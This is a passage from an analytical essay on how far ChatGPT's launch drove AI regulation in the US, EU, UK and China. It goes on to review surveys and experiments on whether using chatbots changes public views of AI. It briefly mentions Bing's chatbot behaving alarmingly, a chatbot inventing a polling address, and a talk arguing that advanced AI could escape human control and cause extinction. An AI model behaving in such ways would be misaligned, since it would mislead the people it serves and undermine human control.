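Questioning the same people twice would have solved that problem, but a larger one would have remained because they had also been exposed to the year's other events. Hatz and colleagues list the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and Google's Bard alongside ChatGPT. The second wave also took place in the same weeks as Altman's Senate hearing and the statement about extinction. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need a group of officials who had lived through the same year without it. A third wave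 in January 2023 would have helped, because ChatGPT was famous by then and most of the other events had not yet happened. Asking officials whether they had used ChatGPT, which the survey did not do, would also have helped.

Polls of the public also have trouble separating ChatGPT's effect from that of other events. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed American adults in late 2021 and again in April and May 2023, and found that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023. The paper names three things that had caught the public's imagination between the surveys: ChatGPT, an open letter of March 2023, and a mid-2022 dispute over whether a Google chatbot called LaMDA was sentient.

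### The rival causes of spring 2023

The LaMDA dispute was the closest thing to a warning without a public demonstration. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that the chatbot had feelings and needed legal protection. Google fired him, and people around the world argued about his claim. But they could not test LaMDA themselves, and nothing like the government activity of 2023 followed. Lemoine's claim was also much easier to dismiss than most of the later warnings.

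Five events in the first half of 2023 could account for some of what governments did. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in February. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May.

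Some of these happened too late to have caused the earliest steps. None of the five had happened when Lieu introduced his resolution and Auchincloss read his speech in January. Parliament's negotiators were discussing duties for every maker of general-purpose AI by early March, before GPT-4 and the letter. Biden had his session with ChatGPT, and Italy issued its order, before Hinton resigned. The Senate hearing and the Downing Street meeting took place before the extinction statement. The statement could still have influenced the British summit, which Sunak announced in June, and the promises companies made at the White House in July.

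Bing's chatbot, Sydney, is the strongest alternative explanation for the response in Washington, where both Lenhart and Gary Marcus described it as a turning point. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and might have added a chatbot to its search engine without ChatGPT's release. But when the *New York Times* printed its columnist's conversation with Sydney, millions of people had recently used ChatGPT, a similar program, and could easily picture what he was describing.

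GPT-4 would have been released even without ChatGPT, and the 2023 open letter was mainly about GPT-4, since it asked for a pause on anything more powerful. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had already raised general-purpose AI with the EU in 2021, but probably few people outside Brussels noticed. Anthis and colleagues describe the 2023 letter as widely read. The public's experience with chatbots can't fully explain that, because the letter also had famous signatories and made a far more startling demand.

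Hinton's standing would have earned him an audience in any year. But he told the *New York Times* that Google had been careful with the technology until Microsoft's chatbot threatened its search business. ChatGPT had also prompted that competition, as Google's earlier "code red" suggests. Without ChatGPT, Hinton might have spoken out later or had less to criticize.

The remarks of Hawley and Venkatasubramanian suggest that the people who received these warnings mostly credit ChatGPT with creating the audience for them. The warnings probably had more influence on the subjects governments then took up, such as extinction and loss of control, because few people would have arrived at those through everyday use of a chatbot.

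Sweden is a useful check, because people there could use ChatGPT as freely as Americans could. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers since the early 2010s. The debate had become more concerned with risk in recent years, but academics led it and politicians were fairly quiet. These findings are preliminary, and Swedish politicians may have seen less to discuss while the EU was writing the law. Still, public access to a chatbot evidently did not make politicians everywhere take up AI.

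### China's rules without public access

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese government blocked its website, as Gordon (2023) reported for *Fortune*. Regulators also told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to give their customers access to it, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by ThePrint. China nevertheless published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, before Biden signed his order or the EU agreed on its law.

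*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the *Interim Measures* as binding rules from seven national authorities. Companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and intellectual property, and deal with prohibited content. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the programs' output must be consistent with "core socialist values".

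The draft would have covered every use of generative AI, including research. The final version applies only to services open to the public in mainland China. *Securing the Future of GenAI* explains the narrower scope as a balance between censorship and the ambition to lead in AI.

China could move quickly because it had already issued two sets of AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives their dates.

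| Chinese rules on | Draft | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | About 6 months |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | January 2023 | About 11 months |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | About 4 months |

Chinese officials signed rules on "deep synthesis", their term for what most people now call generative AI, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules applied to text as well as images and sound, and required companies to review users' requests and the program's output, watermark the results, and prevent fake news. They would have covered a chatbot from the day they took effect, whereas the EU's draft at the time had no settled rules for one.

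The generative AI rules took effect sooner after being drafted than either of the earlier sets, which suggests that ChatGPT had made the matter urgent. But officials also had less to work out, because they could reuse parts of the older rules, including the registry of algorithms.

China is an imperfect comparison because ChatGPT was never wholly absent there. Dozens of accounts on WeChat, Tencent's main app, gave mainland users access through OpenAI's API until several stopped working, according to Feng in the *South China Morning Post*. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation, so the authorities plainly knew about it, and some officials had probably tried it. ChatGPT had also caught Chinese companies off guard, and regulators expected them to build rivals, which they would have to report before launch. China's response is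 therefore evidence of how a government acted when most of its people could not use ChatGPT, rather than how it would have acted if ChatGPT had never existed.

Even so, it shows that a government can make binding rules quickly before millions of its citizens have tried a chatbot. Information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A government that already supervised what people read online could see without a demonstration why a program that writes on any subject might cause it trouble, and it had a regulator with the power to act. The Biden administration similarly had both a reason and the power to act when it issued its chip rules.

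Ordinary people's experience did influence the earlier Chinese rules. Sheehan traces the deep synthesis rules to face-swap videos that caught the public's attention and made regulators think about deepfakes. In 2020, a magazine article described how algorithms endangered food delivery workers by setting their routes and delivery times. It caused an outcry, and within a year officials had added protections for such workers to the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. China therefore had its own demonstrations before ChatGPT, although ideally a demonstration comes before the harm, and the delivery workers were already being harmed.

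China has since expanded its rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that the authorities enforced the rules more strictly this year. A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023, but neither China nor the United States has passed one.

### Attention, opinion and decisions

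There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT had a large effect on policy attention in Washington and London. The first steps in Congress came before any of the rival causes, and people on several sides of the debate describe the same change. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the launch a focusing event, meaning a sudden event that concentrates attention on a problem. It also calls the launch carefully staged, but that does not fit well with a preview that OpenAI's board had not heard about.

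Tweets from before ChatGPT also suggest that Congress would follow the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Congress tended to pay more attention to AI in general, and to its economic side, after the public did, but the study did not find this pattern for AI's ethical problems. Schiff warns that such timing is only limited evidence of influence. Without ChatGPT, attention would probably still have risen in 2023, some months later and perhaps less sharply, when GPT-4 or another company's chatbot reached the public.

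ChatGPT very likely contributed to local officials' growing support for regulation, because it was the most familiar AI product between the two surveys. But support rose by 18 percentage points over the year, and no available evidence shows how much of that was due to ChatGPT rather than to later products or experts' warnings about them.

ChatGPT's effect varied from one decision to another. Italy's order could not have existed without ChatGPT. Without it, the EU would probably have imposed weaker duties on model makers, and later. China would most likely have regulated chatbots anyway, though perhaps more slowly. In Britain, ChatGPT made AI important enough for a summit, but company heads and advisers persuaded Sunak to focus the summit on safety. ChatGPT probably explains why Biden signed a long order as early as 2023, but not why the order covered biological weapons. Members of the US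 Congress tried ChatGPT themselves and watched Altman demonstrate it, but Congress passed no general AI law.

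## Whether trying AI persuades people more than being shown evidence

Support for regulating AI among local American officials rose by 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the surveys could not show whether using ChatGPT had changed anyone's mind. An experiment can show this because the researchers decide who uses the program. Three social scientists ran one with members of the British public in July 2023 and found that people who had just used ChatGPT were less keen on limiting AI than people who had not.

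### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults who already had ChatGPT accounts through the polling company YouGov. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, picked at random, to use ChatGPT for three written tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. Participants improved a rude and badly spelt email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing essays on a universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult text from a practice test for American law schools. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus, so people had a reason to get the most out of the program. The survey typically took 28 minutes, and the questions about AI came straight after the tasks.

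| Statement | Agreed without using ChatGPT | Effect of using it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| Software or a robot is likely to replace me at work within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 (could be chance) |

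Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would fear for their jobs and think worse of AI. But the vast majority of users rated the program useful or very useful, and few seem to have considered how a program that writes a tactful email in seconds might affect jobs that involve writing emails.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error on the question about limits is 3 points, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 14 points. About 58% of users still thought the government should limit some forms of AI, though even an enthusiast could agree with such a mild statement.

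Users were also more likely to say that the government should ensure training for everyone who wants better skills. Their average answer on a five-point scale was 0.21 higher than the other group's, which was already 4.13. Haslberger and colleagues think that using ChatGPT made people confident about their own prospects but concerned for others, so they wanted the state to help those who might lose out.

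The evidence for this explanation is indirect. At the end of the survey, everyone wrote a few sentences about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. The researchers had to discard 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written. The users wrote slightly less than the others about job losses and help for displaced workers, and slightly more about what AI still could not do. If they had been worried about their neighbours' jobs, they might have done the reverse. Perhaps they had found ChatGPT useful and thought everyone should learn to work with such tools.

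*Rage against the machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), the journal version, again reports that using AI did not make people fear for their jobs, and it gives more prominence to the support for training. Users in the published study were also less likely to want restrictions on AI, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). The researchers warned there that people's answers might change once companies used AI more widely and the losers became easier to identify.

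The participants were not typical Britons, since two thirds were men and about four fifths had degrees. They also already knew something about ChatGPT, although 23% said they never used their accounts. People new to ChatGPT might have reacted more strongly.

The choice of tasks probably mattered too. The researchers wanted to showcase what ChatGPT could do in ordinary office work, so the experience was partly curated, and users tried the program on somebody else's questions. If the British users had spent half an hour seeing mistakes like the made-up polling address that Senator Klobuchar received, they might have come away wanting more limits on AI.

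### A short chat, and two years of real use

Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) had tested the effect of less exposure three months earlier, in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, they report that some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The conversation made people fear that chatbot less and enjoy it more, but it also gave them a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities.

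Their wider views barely changed. People became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and they were no more hopeful about what AI might do for society. With only 220 people, Schmidt and colleagues could easily have missed small effects. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who chats with a bot about dinner learns a good deal about that chatbot, a little about similar software in a hospital, and almost nothing about whether a future system could escape human control.

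Other research mostly finds that people with more experience of AI also approve of it more. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites work by Horowitz and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and automated surgery, though not autonomous weapons. Such surveys cannot show whether the experience or the approval came first, because people who like AI are more likely to try it.

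A Danish survey avoids part of this problem because it began shortly before ChatGPT's release. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people about the benefits and risks of medical AI in 2022 and again in 2024. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who had since used ChatGPT thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, which many participants had.

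They conclude that contact with tools like ChatGPT could reduce uncertainty and improve public perception. Their figures for the whole group are less encouraging.

| Main view of AI in healthcare | ChatGPT users, 2022 | ChatGPT users, 2024 | Everyone else, 2022 | Everyone else, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
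| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

The share of Danes who saw mainly benefits in medical AI fell by 5.8 points among both ChatGPT users and non-users. Users who started out positive were more likely to stay positive than non-users who did (71% against 52%), but a much larger share of users had started out positive, so the overall fall was the same. Something evidently made Danes warier of medical AI whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

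The survey also shows why comparisons between users and non-users can mislead. People who later used ChatGPT were already far more favourable to AI in 2022, before any of them had tried it. A survey that began in 2024 would have found the same large gap, and readers might have attributed all of it to using ChatGPT. The participants were 65 years old on average and were judging AI in hospitals rather than AI as a whole.

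### Reading and hearing about AI

A field experiment in February 2023 tested both experience and information. Researchers hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and offered a dull task for $1 and a more flattering one for $3. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a member of staff had, but everyone did the same work, rating the tone of eight comments by experts. Some workers rated comments that were mostly favourable to AI, others rated mostly critical ones, and the rest rated comments about fashion.

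Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether the government should let algorithms rather than people make decisions such as where police patrol and who gets parole or food stamps. About 1,500 people answered. Working for an algorithm had made no measurable difference to their views, even when it had denied them the better job. Those who worked for an algorithm had noticed it, because they were less satisfied and put in less effort.

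The comments did change people's minds, though not by much overall. Workers who had read favourable comments were 12 points more likely than those who had read nothing about AI to want it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who had read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Some of the people who were persuaded had started with the opposite opinion, so the comments did more than reinforce existing views. They had little effect on opinions about parole, where the workers had been most hostile to algorithms.

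In this experiment, evidence persuaded the workers, but having an algorithm allocate their work did not. But that experience was very different from trying ChatGPT, because the workers received one decision and could not ask the machine anything. They also gave their views on governments using AI, which is different from governments regulating it.

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to the warnings of 2023. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

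The audience was already worried at the start. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 50.5%, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave an average of 16.2%. By the end, the audience's average had risen to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before raised theirs, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

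This is weak evidence about the general public. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and they answered the second survey right after the talk, when some may have been inclined to agree with the speaker. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two people studying its effect. The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to attribute to self-selection, since both groups came to the same talk with similar estimates, but the groups were tiny.

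Soares described a danger that his audience had to imagine. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could get something closer to first-hand experience of a danger that had not happened to them. Software asked participants about their lives, wrote the start of a personal story and suggested phrases as they continued it. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the participant in the story faced a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funding for training. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day.

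People who had written themselves into the satellite attack became more supportive of protecting satellites than people who had read an expert's account of such an attack. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to around the 70th percentile. The difference in support for science funding was only 0.16, and that comparison was less fair because the other group read about a girl whose cancer doctors had cured. In both experiments, the stories made the problem feel closer to people's own lives, and the effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject.

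Neither topic was AI regulation, but the result suggests that experiencing a harm can make people want protection from it. The British users had experienced AI's benefits, while the senators who heard Blumenthal's cloned voice had experienced a little of the harm.

None of these researchers compared trying AI with being shown evidence on the same group of officials. To do so, they could give some legislators an hour with a chatbot, others an hour's briefing on its risks, others both, and others neither, then check months later who had sponsored a bill. Haslberger and colleagues suggest a version for the public that would combine use with conflicting information. Officials might well respond differently from the people in these studies, because they have staff to check a claim and some power to act on it. The private evidence that moved the US government in 2026 also went to people whose job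 was to deal with the danger in question.

### A calculation with the British figures

When YouGov asked 34,211 people in April and May 2023 whether they had ever used ChatGPT, about 18% said yes. The Pew Research Center found the same share among American adults that July. If using it cut support for limits on AI by 8 percentage points, and non-users' views stayed the same, support in the whole population would change by

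0.18 × (−8) ≈ −1.4 percentage points.

Support for regulation among local officials rose by 18 points. The direct effect of using AI is far too small to explain this rise, and it is in the opposite direction.

The calculation mixes different groups and questions. The 8 points come from British people with ChatGPT accounts who were asked about limiting "some forms of AI". The 18-point rise comes from elected US officials who were asked whether the government should regulate AI. Officials may have used ChatGPT more than the public did, or reacted to it differently, since thinking about rules is part of their job.

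Even if the British result is wrong for officials and using ChatGPT made them want regulation, most of the 18-point rise in support must have come from something other than their own use of it. If 18% of officials had used it by the second survey, every user would have had to switch to supporting regulation. That would require that none of them had supported it before, though 56% of officials already did in 2022. If half had used it, use would have had to raise support among users by 36 points, about four times the size of the British effect and in the opposite direction.

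### Use and concern from 2021 to 2026

Polls of the American public show a similar gap between use and opinion. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of adults who have used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
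|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | No figure |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points. Fewer than one in five Americans had used ChatGPT by then. If only users had changed their minds, nearly four fifths of them would have had to become mainly concerned, which is hard to believe given the British experiment. Most of the people who became concerned had presumably never tried ChatGPT.

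Over the next three years, the share of people who had used ChatGPT more than doubled, but concern hardly changed. Use could still have affected opinion, because the poll could not detect an effect of the size found in Britain. (The questions also differ, and in 2026 Pew changed how it asked about use.) Another 26% of adults tried ChatGPT between 2023 and 2026. If use made 8% of them less worried, overall concern would fall by about 2 points, and a little bad news about AI could easily cancel that out.

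### How people who had not tried it came to worry

News coverage is the most obvious way the launch could have changed people's views. Articles about AI became far more common afterward and mentioned dangers more often, which fits the jump in American concern. News coverage would also explain why Danish users and non-users lost enthusiasm for medical AI at the same rate, since both groups read the news. Isaksen and colleagues mention media coverage as a possible outside influence. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, eight short comments shifted people's views for several days.

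*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites earlier research finding that news reports tended to stress AI's benefits and play down its risks. On Mechanical Turk, favourable comments had a stronger effect than critical ones. News coverage could therefore have made people more relaxed about AI, but it probably raised concern in 2023 because so much of it was about fraud, lost jobs and experts' fears of extinction.

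Hearing about AI may also affect attention more than opinion. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which uses a German survey from 2023, finds that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about the EU's rules, but were not directly more likely to support legal requirements. Support depended more on whether people thought the existing rules went far enough. Headlines could thus have made millions of people aware of AI as a political question without changing their opinions on it.

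Another possibility is that people worry about what others will do with AI. A teacher may find ChatGPT excellent for planning lessons and still worry that her pupils will use it to write their essays. The American polls fit this fairly well. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly three in five users feel more productive. Yet 40% of Americans expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 31% expect it to be bad for them personally.

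This explanation does not easily fit the British experiment, where users were supposedly concerned for others but wanted fewer limits on AI and asked for training instead. Training is a natural remedy for lost jobs, though, and useless against cheating or fraud, and Haslberger and colleagues did not ask about policies against those. Concern for others may lead people to support different policies depending on which harm they have in mind.

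A chatbot's usefulness is also much easier to see than its dangers. Someone who asks for a better email gets one within seconds and can judge it immediately. The harm to employment appears only when thousands of companies use chatbots this way. This accounts for the British result and for the limited effect of Schmidt's conversations. It suggests that most of the worry came from something other than people's own use, though it doesn't explain why concern rose.

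Young Americans use AI more than older Americans but are also more worried about it, so use alone does not explain how worried people are. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 55% of under-30s are now more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points from 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among older people rose mainly in the first two years, while among the young it is still rising.

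Jobs are a likely reason. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of under-30s who expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young people may have learned from years of use what they could not learn in half an hour, such as how much of an entry-level job a chatbot can do. Or they may have learned it from rejected job applications, and would worry as much if they had never used ChatGPT. The polls cannot separate these explanations, but they do show that heavy use and growing concern can go together, so the reassuring effect of a first trial may not last.

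The last explanation, which may matter more for governments, is about what people know of each other's awareness of AI, rather than what they believe about it. A senator who saw a private showing of DALL-E in 2021 had no reason to think that voters had heard of it. By early 2023 a senator could assume that colleagues, reporters and many voters knew about ChatGPT, and that they assumed she did too. Even if nobody had become more worried, she could now give a speech about AI without first explaining what it was, and she risked looking out of touch if she ignored it.

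Shared knowledge of this kind would explain why Congress took up AI even though most Americans had not tried a chatbot, and it fits Hawley's remark that the May 2023 hearing could not have happened a year earlier. Shared knowledge would matter less to an agency that can act alone, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

The polls can't test this idea because they measure what people think about AI, not what they believe others have seen. Researchers could test it directly by telling some legislators, chosen at random, how many of their constituents had used a chatbot, telling the rest nothing, and counting how many in each group raised the subject in the next session.
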